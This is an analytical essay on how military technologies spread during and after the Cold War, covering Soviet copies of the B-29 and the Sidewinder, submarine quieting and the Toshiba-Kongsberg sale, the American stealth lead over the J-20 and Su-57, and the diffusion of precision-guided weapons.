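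Soviet engineers copying the B-29 had to redesign more of it than the popular story suggests. The American bomber's skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick, but Soviet mills rolled metric sheet, so Tupolev used thicknesses from 0.8 to 1.8 millimetres, depending on the strength needed. The finished bomber weighed only 1 per cent more than the original. He replaced the American engine with a Soviet one, which Soviet industry could make because it had built Wright engines under licence for years. No Soviet factory could make the huge tyres, so agents bought them abroad as war surplus. The engineers did copy the remote-controlled gun system, which Western observers had thought they could not do.

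Boeing took about 25 months to get from the prototype order in August 1940 to the B-29's first flight. Soviet engineers took almost as long to copy the finished aircraft, though they were also building the factories and supply industry for a production model. Their copy, the Tu-4, had overheating engines and faulty landing gear and became truly operational only in 1948 and 1949, a fielding lag of four to five years from the B-29's first raid in June 1944.

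Estimates of the time saved are poor. The Cold War Museum's *Contributed Short Stories* says Stalin expected a Soviet design to take over five years, but it gives no source. If so, copying the B-29 saved about three years. The saving might have been smaller if Tupolev's own bomber had not been cancelled, but Air & Space Forces Magazine describes that project as behind schedule and without essential navigation equipment. The copy was also ageing when it arrived. By late 1950 MiG-15s were shooting down B-29s over Korea, which helped convince the Soviet air force that the Tu-4 was obsolete. The lasting gain was that the Soviet aircraft industry learned to make pressurised cabins, electronics and the materials for them.

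### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The Sidewinder is an American air-to-air missile that steers towards the heat of a jet engine. *Freedom's "Flying Snake"* (Young, 2021) describes how a small team at a US Navy test station in California kept the design simple, using existing parts where possible and making the missile no larger than a standard 5-inch rocket. The missile first worked in September 1953 and reached the fleet in July 1956.

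Taiwanese pilots first used the Sidewinder missile in combat in September 1958, against Chinese fighters over the Taiwan Strait. (Young gives the 22nd, other accounts the 24th.) Several missiles fell unexploded on Chinese soil, and a Chinese pilot reportedly flew home with one stuck in his aircraft. Missilery.info dates the first captured missile to early 1958, which is hard to reconcile with a first combat use in September.

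In November 1958 a Soviet design bureau under Ivan Toropov, apparently the engineer who had copied the B-29's gun controls, sent experts to China. The Chinese handed over missiles and parts but delayed giving up the heat-sensing seeker. In return, the Soviets were to share what they learned. Missilery.info puts the first launches of the copy, the K-13, in March 1959, only four months after the experts arrived, so the first rounds were probably not complete copies. In December a K-13 shot down a pilotless MiG-15, and series production began in February 1960, about 16 months after the Taiwanese had fired their missiles. The air force formally accepted an improved version in March 1962, and by then the Soviets had sent China the drawings and several samples.

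Toropov's team copied the Sidewinder's shape and layout but not everything inside. Soviet chemists could not match the solid rocket fuel, so the K-13 had a less effective motor. Two institutes competed to design a seeker modelled on the American one. Allowing the production missile 22 seconds to get ready to fire, instead of 11, made it easier to manufacture. The missiles Soviet designers had been developing themselves were larger, more complicated and far less reliable, and the most valuable thing they learned from the Sidewinder may have been its simplicity.

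The Soviet Union obtained a newer Sidewinder with a cooled seeker during the Vietnam War, and it took much longer to copy. The Soviet government started the project in November 1967, and the copy entered service in January 1974. Young writes that the North Vietnamese also knew the Sidewinder's full specifications through Soviet spying, which helped their pilots evade it.

### How many months each route saved

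The copying times come from dated records and are fairly reliable. The time saved is how much longer the receiver would have needed alone, which nobody could observe. The last column therefore rates only the evidence for the time saved.

| Route | Case | Time taken | Months saved | Evidence for the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Soviet atomic bomb | 48 months from crash programme to test | 12 to 24 | Fair: informed estimates agree, but uranium may have set the pace |
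| Espionage | Soviet weapons projects, early 1980s | Varied | Up to 24 late in a project, up to 60 early | Fair: CIA maximums, based on Soviet documents |
| Capture | B-29 to Tu-4 | 23 months to first flight | About 36 | Weak: an unsourced remark attributed to Stalin |
| Capture | Sidewinder to K-13 | About 16 months to series production | Unknown | None |
| Conscripted experts | German rocket and engine teams | Varied | Unknown | None |
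| Sale | Nene to Soviet Union | About 18 months to copies in fighters | 12 to 24 | Weak: inferred from later Soviet engines |
| Sale | Spey to China | 28 years to certification | Probably none | Good: a new engine normally takes less time |
| Reinvention | British and German jets | 21 months between first flights | 0 | Good, if von Ohain did not use Whittle's patent |

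## How long did the American leads in quiet submarines and stealth aircraft last?

The United States sent its first submarine with fully sound-isolated machinery to sea in 1961, and the Soviet Union did the same about 17 years later. An American unit was flying stealth aircraft by 1983, and no rival had any in service until 2017. The principles behind both technologies were public, but rivals lagged because the engineering was hard and they spent their money on other things for years.

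### How submarines find each other

Seawater blocks light and radar but can carry sound for hundreds of miles, so submarines mostly find each other by sound. A crew can send out a pulse and wait for the echo (active sonar), but the pulse gives away the submarine's position. Crews therefore prefer passive sonar, which only picks up sound from other vessels. The crew of the quieter submarine usually hears the other first and can follow it or fire before being detected.

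Engineers write the condition for detecting a submarine in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power:

SL − TL ≥ NL − AG + DT

SL is the noise the target makes, and TL is the sound lost on the way to the listener. NL is the background noise at the listener, AG is the gain from combining many underwater microphones, and DT is the margin an operator needs to recognise a signal. If sound spreads equally in all directions, TL grows as 20 log₁₀ r, where r is the distance. Making a boat 6 decibels quieter therefore halves the distance at which a given listener can hear it, and making it 20 decibels quieter divides that distance by ten. These figures vary in the real ocean, where sound bends and reflects. A listener's own machinery raises NL, so a quieter boat also hears better.

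Most of a submarine's noise comes from its machinery and propeller. Turbines, gears, generators and pumps vibrate at steady frequencies, and the hull passes those tones into the water. From the 1950s the US Navy could pick them out at very long range with SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed. At high speed, the pressure on the propeller's blades drops so far that bubbles form and collapse noisily (cavitation). Even at low speed, each blade thumps slightly as it passes through the uneven flow behind the hull. With seven blades turning twice a second, the thumps produce a tone at 14 hertz. A strongly curved, swept-back blade meets the uneven flow gradually and thumps less, but it is hard to cut accurately.

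### How the Americans quietened their boats

Owen Cote's *The Third Battle* (2003), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, describes the first two submarines that the Navy designed to hunt nuclear submarines. USS Tullibee had an electric drive instead of the noisy reduction gears that let a fast turbine drive a slow propeller. It was excellent at detecting sound but could barely reach 20 knots. USS Thresher kept the gears but had its engineering plant mounted on a flexible raft inside the hull, so much less of the vibration reached the water. The raft made the boat bigger, more expensive and a few knots slower. The plant's cooling water also had to enter the hull at great pressure through flexible pipes, which were very difficult to engineer.

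Thresher joined the fleet in 1961 and sank in 1963, but every later American class descended from it. The Sturgeon class of 1967 was quieter and slower still. The Navy also used SOSUS to listen to its own submarines, and its engineers worked to reduce the noises the listeners detected, such as the tones from Thresher's propeller during its early trials. The listeners and engineers competed with each other, and both improved.

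Robert Morse, the Navy's assistant secretary for research, told Congress in 1965 that there were "no secrets or no real magic" in quieting submarines. He said engineers had gone over every piece of machinery, mounting and connection to the sea, in many small steps. The shipyards had to be just as careful. Cote quotes an account of USS Gurnard, a Sturgeon-class boat that was surprisingly noisy despite its good design. The noise came from many small flaws in contractors' equipment that the yard had not checked properly, and the Navy had to impose strict and costly inspections on its suppliers.

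### From Victor III to Akula

Morse also told Congress that the Soviets would eventually take the same steps. From the early 1960s, American planners expected the Soviets to build quiet submarines, and were pleasantly surprised each time they didn't. The second Soviet generation, which entered service from 1968, was still easy to hear, and by some measures the American advantage had grown by the early 1970s. As late as 1976, Navy specialists lost credibility because they had wrongly predicted that the new Delta missile submarine would be quiet.

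Soviet designers had put much of their effort into speed. The Alfa class had a titanium hull and an unusually compact reactor and could reach 41 knots. American analysts took it very seriously and began an expensive programme of faster torpedoes, but the Soviet navy put only six Alfas into service. Morse gives a good explanation for the Soviet neglect of noise. American designers knew how easily a noisy boat could be found because their own colleagues kept finding them, while Soviet designers had no listeners of that quality to show them the problem.

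The Victor III, which the Soviets began deploying in 1978, was their first submarine to surprise the Americans by being quiet. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, later admitted that the Navy had misjudged it. In 1984 he testified that towed arrays, long lines of microphones pulled behind a ship or submarine, still found it every time at low frequencies, where propeller tones lie. Cote infers that the Soviets had by then quietened the machinery, probably with rafts like Thresher's, but still had noisy propellers.

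The Soviets also reduced propeller noise in the Akula class, which followed in the mid-1980s. The Akula could slip past SOSUS, and one participant in a hunt for one recalled that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to keep track of it. According to Cote, it was as quiet, or nearly as quiet, as the Sturgeons and the early boats of the next American class, the Los Angeles.

| American boats | Soviet match | Lag |
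|---|---|---|
| Thresher, 1961 (machinery on a raft) | Victor III, 1978 | 17 years |
| Sturgeon, 1967 (overall noise) | Akula, about 1985 | about 18 years |
| Early Los Angeles class, 1976 (overall noise) | Akula, about 1985 | about 9 years |
| Latest Los Angeles boats of the 1980s | None by 1990 | Open |

The American monopoly on nuclear submarines with isolated machinery lasted 17 years. The lead in overall quietness lasted longer, because the Americans kept improving. Akula was also not typical of the Soviet fleet. Soviet missile submarines stayed louder than the best attack boats, partly because the navy found it hard to force quality control on shipyards that answered to powerful ministries of their own.

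### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

Many people in Washington explained the quiet Soviet boats more simply, saying that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviets the means to make them. According to Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* ("Silent propeller in a political storm"), the deal began in the autumn of 1979, when the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, to find a supplier of milling machines. The firm's Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba.

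Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four MBP-110 machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could cut a propeller up to 11 metres across. It could move along nine axes at once to follow the curves of a complicated blade. The Soviet buyers insisted that the controllers, the computers that steer the cutting, come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker that had recently won a large order in the Soviet Union. Kongsberg signed its contract for about $2 million on 24 April 1981.

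The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist countries. At the time, CoCom members were allowed to sell the Soviet Union controllers for at most two axes. The committee was a "gentlemen's agreement" with no treaty behind it (Wrubel 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*), and it left each government to enforce the rules at home.

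Both companies lied to their governments. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis machine, the TDP 70/110, to a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were for less capable machinery. C. Itoh, a large trading house, replaced Wako Koeki as broker because officials were already watching Wako Koeki for its trade with Vietnam. Customs officers in Japan and Norway checked the paperwork but rarely the goods. Toshiba later commissioned an inquiry from an American law firm. The Christian Science Monitor quoted the inquiry's lead investigator as saying that the top level of Toshiba Machine had authorised the sales, and Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reported that the company had burned records.

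The machines reached the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and the first half of 1984. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), workers had installed two of them by December 1983. In April 1983 Toshiba Machine also agreed to sell four five-axis machines, which it disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million. All four were running by late 1984.

Kumagai revealed the sale in a letter to CoCom in December 1985. Wako Koeki had dismissed him, and he had allegedly threatened to expose the deal unless Toshiba paid him, which Toshiba refused to do. By another account, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced this to the sale. Both accounts could be true. Investigators spent 1986 on the case, and the United States told Norway about it in January 1987.

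The Japanese government banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, a penalty worth an estimated $100 million or more, and barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. Police arrested several employees, and executives resigned from Toshiba Machine and its parent company. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. The Japanese parliament tightened the export law, which until then had let the trade ministry restrict exports only for economic reasons, according to a National Academies publication.

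American politicians wanted harsher penalties. Senator Jesse Helms called the sales treason against the free world, and a member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public. In June 1987 the Senate voted to ban imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg for at least two years. Congress passed a milder law in August 1988, which banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and stopped the federal government from buying from their parent companies.

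### Did the machines quieten the Soviet submarines?

King's College London records an allegation that the sale made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody knew the true figure. A twentyfold drop in noise power is 13 decibels, which would cut detection distance by a factor of about 4.5 in the simple case where sound spreads evenly in all directions. That would be a large effect, but given the dates, the sale could not have caused most of it.

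| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | John Walker, an American sailor, starts selling naval secrets to the Soviet Union |
| 1978 | First Victor III deployed |
| April 1981 | Kongsberg signs its contract |
| December 1983 | Two nine-axis machines installed in Leningrad |
| 1984 or 1985 | First Akula launched |
| Late 1984 | Five-axis machines running |
| May 1985 | FBI arrests Walker |

The machines cannot explain the Victor III's quietness, because it was at sea five years before they arrived. They are also a poor explanation for the first Akula's quietness. The National Interest's *Russia's Akula-Class Submarines Were Stealth Sharks (Thanks to Japan)* dates its launch to 1985, but most naval references give July 1984, seven months after the first two machines were in place, and the designers had settled the hull and machinery years earlier. A shipyard can fit a new propeller late in construction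 or replace one afterwards, though, so the machines could have helped with later Akulas and with refits of older boats.

Watkins's 1984 testimony fits this reading. By then the Soviets had already quietened the Victor III's machinery without Toshiba's help, but its propeller noise still made it detectable. A nine-axis machine helps make quieter propellers. Cote credits the sale with better propellers and treats the quieter machinery as a separate achievement.

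Toshiba argued that the Soviets had the technology anyway, because their yard had similar French machines, which had reportedly been seen there in 1983 (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba: Soviets Already Had Technology*). An American source told the newspaper that the submarines became quieter only after Toshiba's machines arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the Victor III. An opinion piece in the same newspaper, *Toshiba Sales and the Soviets*, cited a Pentagon estimate that the Soviets could have been using the technology from 1981. That cannot refer to Toshiba's MBP-110s, which did not arrive until 1983. If the French machines were as good, Toshiba's contribution was smaller still. The sale probably brought forward the last stage of quietening by a few years at most.

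The Walker spy ring fits the dates better. John Walker, who served in the US Navy for 20 years, ran a ring of four men. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), he and Jerry Whitworth had access to cipher machines and their keys, communications with missile submarines, and reports on how well American attack submarines did against Soviet ones. Watkins said the greatest potential damage was to anti-submarine warfare. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, concluded that the Soviet Union had made significant gains in naval warfare because of Walker, according to USNI News (2014).

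The Soviets could learn from Walker's material that the Americans were routinely finding and following their submarines, which would have given them a reason to spend money on quietening. The timing fits the Victor III, which appeared about a decade after Walker's first deliveries, roughly the time it takes to design and build a class of submarine. But the noisy Delta of 1976 also came nine years after Walker began, which counts against this explanation. Walker's effect on Soviet tactics is better documented. In the late 1970s the Soviet navy began keeping its missile submarines close to home and guarding them with its best attack boats, which puzzled American analysts until Walker's arrest. Nobody has published a Soviet document that links his reports to a decision about noise. Even if they did prompt one, Walker could only alert the Soviets to the problem, and their own engineers still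 had to build the rafts that made the submarines quieter.

### Why nobody bothered with radar stealth

Aircraft designers face a similar problem with radar, but the math is less favorable. Radar cross-section measures how large an object appears to a radar. It is the area that would return an equally strong echo if it intercepted the radar's beam and scattered it equally in all directions. Shape affects it far more than size does. A flat plate facing the radar has a cross-section much larger than its actual area, but tilting the plate sends almost all of the energy away from the radar.

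A radar beam weakens as it spreads on the way out, and the echo weakens again on the way back. The strength of the echo therefore falls with the fourth power of distance, and the range at which a radar can detect an aircraft depends on the fourth root of its cross-section σ:

R₂/R₁ = (σ₂/σ₁)^¼

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section cuts the range at which radar can detect it by only 16 per cent. A designer must make the cross-section 10,000 times smaller to cut that range by a factor of ten. Halving a submarine's noise power cuts the range of a passive sonar by 29 per cent in the simple case, because the sound travels one way. Brow reports that aircraft designers in the early 1970s thought reducing the cross-section was not worth the effort, and that US Air Force researchers doubted anyone could reduce it by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

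A reduction of that size is still very valuable. If an aircraft's cross-section falls by a factor of 1,000, a radar that could detect it at 300 kilometres can detect it only within 53. Radar stations whose coverage once overlapped may then no longer do so, and a pilot who knows where the stations are can fly through the gaps.

Engineers lacked a way to calculate the radar echo from a given shape. In 1962, Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, published much of what they needed. The standard method treated each point on a surface as part of an endless flat plane. That works in the middle of a panel but fails near the edges, which scatter energy in all directions. Ufimtsev worked out a correction for the edges, so engineers could add up the contributions of every panel and edge to predict the echo of the whole aircraft.

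The US Air Force translated his work in 1971. In 1974 engineers at Skunk Works, the secretive design division of the aircraft company Lockheed, began to work on an aircraft made of flat, angled panels, because their computers could not yet handle curved surfaces. The project produced the F-117.

### Why the United States used a Soviet theory first

The Americans had more use for stealth than the Soviets did. American bomber crews expected to fly into the densest air defences in the world, and Soviet-built missiles had shot down many American aircraft over Vietnam and Israeli ones in the October 1973 war. The Soviet Union mostly expected to defend its own airspace and spent its money on radars and missiles. Weinberger claimed in 1987 that the American ability to get through Soviet defences had forced the Soviets to spend the equivalent of more than $120 billion on air defence.

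Brow argues that the Soviet Union could have built a stealth aircraft and chose not to. He supports this with an index of national power on which the Soviet Union scored slightly higher than the United States throughout the 1980s. The index includes soldiers, military spending, steel, energy and population, but not computers. Lockheed needed computers to apply the theory, and the Soviet Union was well behind in them. Soviet priorities probably account for much of the delay, but the index doesn't show that Soviet industry could have built a stealth aircraft.

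Secrecy also helped prolong the lead in stealth. The first study contracts were unclassified because nobody knew whether stealth would matter. After Lockheed won the prototype contract in April 1976, the Pentagon classified the programme so tightly that it would not admit the programme existed. Alan Brown, one of the designers, explained that this kept rivals from learning that anyone had solved the problem. Most people thought it could not be solved, or would take a generation, so they had little reason to fund work on it. Soviet physicists had the theory for more than a decade without recognising its value.

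### The lag to the J-20 and the Su-57

The first F-117 unit became operational in secret at a base in Nevada in October 1983. Most histories of the aircraft give that date, though the Gillis, in The Diplomat, give 1987. In November 1988 the Air Force admitted that the aircraft existed, and in 1989 it first used the F-117 in combat, in Panama. In 1991 it sent F-117s against Baghdad, where they made up 2.5 per cent of the force and attacked 31 per cent of the first day's targets. The F-22, a supersonic stealth fighter, became operational in December 2005.

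China's defence ministry announced in September 2017 that its J-20 stealth fighter had entered service. Russia's air force received its first production Su-57 in December 2020.

| American aircraft | To China's J-20 | To Russia's Su-57 |
|---|---|---|
| F-117 attack aircraft, October 1983 | 34 years | 37 years |
| F-22 fighter, December 2005 | 12 years | 15 years |
| B-2 bomber, December 1993 | No Chinese equivalent in over 30 years | No Russian equivalent in over 30 years |

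The American lead in stealth aircraft over the J-20 was 34 years measured from the F-117, or 12 years measured from the F-22. The F-22 is much closer to the J-20 in purpose, since the F-117 was slow, had no radar and could not fight other aircraft. But the F-22 was the third American stealth aircraft, and starting with it leaves out two decades in which only the United States had any. The 34-year figure is more useful to an air-defence commander because it measures how long the enemy alone had aircraft that radars could barely see. A fighter pilot may care more about how long the F-22 went without a rival of its own kind, which was 12 years, or longer if the J-20 is not its equal. Under the definition of the fielding lag, the figure for stealth aircraft as a whole is 34 years.

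The F-22 prototype first flew in September 1990, the Su-57 prototype in January 2010 and the J-20 prototype in January 2011. The American lead was therefore 19 to 20 years measured by first flights, but only 12 to 15 years measured by entry into service. The United States took 15 years to get from prototype to operational fighter, while China took less than seven. A good part of the American lead disappeared because the United States was slow to field an aircraft it had already flown.

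Analysts disagree about how good the copies are. In 2019 the Gillis argued that the small wings near the J-20's nose made it easier to detect than the F-22, that its engines were too weak, and that its flight software was troublesome. They judged it comparable to the F-117 in some respects and behind it in others. China has since fitted the J-20 with Chinese-made engines. Analysts doubt the Su-57's stealth even more, and if it doesn't count as a stealth aircraft, Russia's lag has not ended.

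Most outside estimates in 2025 put China's J-20 fleet at about 300, against the 187 operational F-22s that the United States built before it closed the production line in 2011. At roughly 100 a year, China would have about 400 J-20s by late 2026, though that is a projection and China does not publish its numbers. It has also begun fielding a second stealth fighter, the J-35, which it flew from the aircraft carrier *Fujian* in 2025. Russia ordered 76 Su-57s in 2019 and had received perhaps two or three dozen by 2025. The United States still has the most stealth aircraft by a wide margin, because it had built more than 1,000 F-35s for itself and its allies by early 2024.

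Brow dates the end of the American advantage much earlier, to 2002, when China and Russia had begun to build defences meant to keep American forces at a distance. That is the date of the first public papers on the subject by a Washington think tank, so it marks when analysts noticed the problem. No rival had its own stealth aircraft for another 15 years.

### Why stealth stayed exclusive for longer

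In both cases the know-how lay in production. The Gillis note that a small dimple in a submarine's hull or a couple of badly tightened fasteners on a jet can be enough to make it detectable. They see this as part of a general rise in complexity that makes weapons harder to imitate. Their 2019 Washington Post article, *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, adds that the last 10 per cent of the work on the F-117 accounted for an estimated 40 per cent of the cost. China has reportedly stolen more than 50 terabytes of data on American stealth fighters, radars, missiles and engines, and it examined the wreck of an F-117 that Serbia shot down in 1999. The Gillis think such material helps most when a country has nearly succeeded and is stuck on one or two problems. China was far from that stage for most of the period.

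Few countries could compete in either field, and for about a decade almost none could compete in stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union was a full competitor to the United States in submarines throughout the Cold War. But it was months from collapse when the F-117's raids on Baghdad showed what the aircraft could do, and the only prototype of its planned new fighter, a MiG, did not fly until 2000. China began its own stealth programme only around the turn of the century. It then took about 15 years to field the J-20, while the United States took 24 years to get from its first requirement for the F-22 to a working squadron. The 34-year American lead in stealth is therefore weaker evidence that stealth is hard to copy than it seems, because for much of that time no country able to copy it was seriously trying.

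It is also easier for a rival to catch up gradually in submarines than in stealth aircraft. Every few decibels shorten the distance at which an enemy can hear a boat, and Soviet engineers could quieten the machinery on one class and the propeller on the next, using a milling machine from Japan for the hardest part. Radar detection range falls only with the fourth root of an aircraft's cross-section, so an aircraft with half the usual cross-section is barely safer than an ordinary one. A country therefore has to pay for most of a stealth programme before it gets anything useful.

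## How did precision-guided weapons spread?

Precision-guided weapons can correct their course after launch. No country had them to itself for long. According to *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts 2007), the German navy introduced a sound-homing torpedo in March 1943, and an American one sank a German submarine two months later. The United States had a longer monopoly on the network of sensors, communications and commanders that finds a target and gets a weapon to it before it moves. The Americans had a working version by 2003, and no rival has yet run one worldwide.

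### Laser and satellite guidance

To use a laser-guided bomb, an aircrew points a laser at the target, and a sensor in the bomb's nose picks up the reflected light. The sensor has four quadrants. If the light falls mostly on one of them, fins steer the bomb until the light is centered. The crew has to drop the bomb into a cone rising from the target, where the sensor can detect the reflected light. At 12,000 feet that cone is about 6,000 feet wide.

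American crews first used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam in 1968. One F-4 fighter circled for about 30 seconds, holding a laser beam on the target, while another dropped the bomb. In 1969 the Air Force dropped 1,601 laser-guided bombs of 2,000 pounds, and 61 per cent hit the target directly. Earlier in the war, pilots diving on well-defended targets in North Vietnam had put only about half of their ordinary bombs within 500 feet of the target. The United States flew about 870 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge between 1965 and 1968 and lost eleven planes without bringing it down. On 13 May 1972, fourteen F-4s carrying 24 laser-guided bombs, along with some ordinary ones, knocked a span off its support.

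The US Air Force then largely neglected laser-guided bombs for almost two decades. General John Vogt, who had relied on them over North Vietnam, argued that cloud and darkness would make them useless in Europe for most of the year. Watts, who flew F-4s in Vietnam, also blames fighter culture, where a pilot's standing depended on skill at dive-bombing.

The F-16 fighter gave the sceptics a better argument, because its bombing computer made unguided bombs look almost as accurate as guided ones. An unguided bomb's miss distance is roughly the aiming error, measured as an angle, multiplied by the distance to the target. An error of 5 milliradians means a miss of 5 feet for every 1,000 feet of distance. A bomb released at 3,500 feet in a 45-degree dive is about 4,950 feet from its target and misses by about 25 feet. Over Iraq in 1991, pilots often released at 18,000 feet to stay above anti-aircraft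 guns, and at the same dive angle the same error produced a miss of about 127 feet. A guided bomb corrects most of that error as it falls.

Satellite guidance made it possible to bomb accurately through cloud. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a tail kit, costing about $27,000, that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. Its receiver works out the bomb's position from Global Positioning System (GPS) signals, and motion sensors keep the bomb on course between readings or if an enemy jams the signal. The bomb flies to a set of coordinates, so nobody has to see the target. American forces first used it in 1999, against Serbia.

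| War | Guided share of American air munitions |
|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1962–1973 | About 0.3 per cent by weight (laser-guided bombs only) |
| Iraq, 1991 | Under 8 per cent |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 30 to 35 per cent |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | Somewhat under 60 per cent |
| Iraq, 2003 | Over 60 per cent |

The figures for Vietnam and the two Iraq wars come from Watts, and those for 1999 and 2001–02 are approximate because official counts differ. According to Watts's *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (2013), the guided share rose after 1991 mostly because the Americans dropped far fewer unguided munitions, from more than 210,000 in 1991 to fewer than 10,000 in 2003.

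The effectiveness of a guided bomb depends on the information its crew has. On 7 May 1999 American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five guided bombs, killing three people, because planners had supplied the wrong coordinates. China rejected the American apology because its leaders did not believe the Americans could make such a mistake.

### Find, fix, pass on, strike, assess

Soviet theorists used the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for a system that links sensors, communications, command and guided weapons so that a target is hit soon after it is found. China's DF-21D, a ballistic missile for use against aircraft carriers, is a good example of a weapon that depends on such a system, because every step is hard when the target is a moving ship.

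1. **Find.** A radar that bounces its signal off the upper atmosphere can detect a group of ships far out in the Pacific.
2. **Fix.** That radar's long wavelengths make the position too vague to aim at, so satellites or aircraft have to refine it.
3. **Pass on.** The position has to reach the launcher and then the missile in flight. The DF-21D needs about ten minutes to cover 1,000 nautical miles. In that time a carrier at 30 knots can go five nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of π × 5², or about 79 square nautical miles.
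4. **Strike.** The warhead's own sensor takes over for the last stretch.
5. **Assess.** Someone checks whether the missile hit and decides whether to fire again.

Hitting a fixed target requires much less. When an F-117 bombed Baghdad's telephone exchange on the first night of the 1991 war, intelligence officers already knew where the building was. Watts counts that raid as "short-range" precision strike and reserves "long-range" for attacks that need a network working in almost real time, however far the weapon flies.

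By that standard the United States did not have a reconnaissance-strike complex in 1991. Its aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 100 of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, but researchers could not confirm any of these kills after the war. By 2003 the network was fast enough for a B-1 bomber to hit a building in Baghdad twelve minutes after commanders decided to attack it, but they were acting on a bad report that Saddam Hussein was inside. He survived, and the bombs killed civilians.

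### Why the Soviet Union had the idea but not the complex

By the late 1970s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, thought his tank armies had greatly reduced the threat from NATO. American engineers were then developing a way to destroy those armies far behind the front. Their Assault Breaker project, which ran from 1978 to 1982, used an airborne radar to track moving vehicles, a ground station to process the data, and missiles to release small guided munitions over the targets.

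The tests were small, but Soviet strategists took them seriously. *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes a historian's remark that the Soviet strategists thought the Americans were "scientific magicians". Soviet writers expected a single shot from a guided weapon to kill its target 60 to 90 per cent of the time, and expected these weapons to reach ten times deeper than in the Second World War. In May 1984 Ogarkov wrote that new conventional weapons would be at least ten times as destructive and approach weapons of mass destruction in effect. The Soviet leadership removed him from his post that September.

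The Soviet Union had the guided weapons and the theory, but the CIA estimated in 1985 that it was as much as a decade behind in the computers needed to connect them, and it could not afford to catch up. Watts sees this as part of why Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew from the military competition, though the state of the economy alone might have been reason enough.

The Soviets understood the idea of precision-guided weapons early because it threatened them. A small American test persuaded them about twenty years before the Americans could reliably repeat it. This warning came well before the American monopoly, but it did not help the Soviets because they lacked the necessary computers.

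### Buying, making and running

Buying guided weapons takes money and a willing seller, while making them takes factories and electronics. Running the full complex also takes satellites, communications, and years of practice sharing information across services.

| | Bought guided weapons | Made its own | Ran the full complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | 1943; laser-guided bombs from 1968 | By 2003, worldwide |
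| Soviet Union, later Russia | – | Laser-guided bombs from the mid-1970s | By about 2024, near the front in Ukraine |
| Britain and France | Britain used American laser-guided bombs in 1982 | France had laser-guided missiles by 1991 | Only with American help |
| China | Russian bombs and missiles from about 2000 | Ballistic missiles in the 1990s, guided bombs in the 2000s | Perhaps by 2020, near its own coast |

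The ability to make laser-guided bombs spread to the Soviet Union in about seven years. By 2013, Watts listed ten countries that produced short-range guided weapons, including India and Iran, and many of them would sell to anyone who could pay.

The full complex spread more slowly than many American analysts expected in the early 1990s, when they thought other major powers would copy it fairly quickly. Watts gives two main reasons. Only the United States had commitments around the world, and then two long wars against insurgents, that made such a system seem worth the expense. Integration was also extraordinarily hard, even for the Americans. In the 2007 study, Watts also cited the yearly cost of the GPS satellites and expected the United States to remain the only country able to afford such a system for perhaps another decade or two.

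China did the most to end the monopoly. In 1993, after watching the war in Iraq, President Jiang Zemin ordered the armed forces to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions". In 1996 the United States sent two carrier groups towards Taiwan, and CNAS writes that China could not even track them. China increased military spending by at least 620 per cent in real terms between 1996 and 2015, or about 11 per cent a year. CNAS describes a three-phase plan for China to compete from behind, reach rough parity, and then move ahead. It concedes that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims this way, so the plan is partly inferred from what China bought.

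In 2012 the Pentagon estimated that China had 1,000 to 1,200 short-range ballistic missiles, enough to cover Taiwan, but only 75 to 100 medium-range DF-21s. Watts noted that China had never tested the anti-ship version from start to finish against a moving ship. In 2020 China completed BeiDou, its own worldwide satellite navigation system. That August it fired anti-ship missiles into the South China Sea, and a retired Chinese officer later claimed that they had hit a moving ship. In 2024 the Pentagon reported to Congress that China had about 1,300 medium-range missiles.

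If China could run the full complex near its own coast by 2020, the fielding lag was about 17 years. The 2020 date is uncertain because China has not used the system in war. For a complex that works anywhere in the world, the lag is at least 23 years, because no rival has fielded one yet. The 17-year figure is the relevant one for planning the defence of Taiwan.

### Cheap precision by drone

American forces relied on cheap bombs dropped from expensive aircraft. A Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a target 900 nautical miles away as accurately as a laser-guided bomb can from a few miles, but it costs about $1.4 million. In 2007 Watts considered the problem of long-range accuracy solved, but not the problem of its cost. Even cheap guidance kits ran short in Afghanistan, where American forces used about half of their roughly 10,000 JDAMs in the first nine weeks.

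Drones made precision affordable for countries that could never have built the American system. In its 44-day war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020, Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2 drones, which cost roughly $5 million each, and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle until the operator picks a target and then dive into it. It also flew old biplanes without pilots to make Armenian air-defence crews reveal their positions. Analysts using photographs and videos counted more than 200 lost Armenian tanks, though Azerbaijani soldiers had captured many of them intact.

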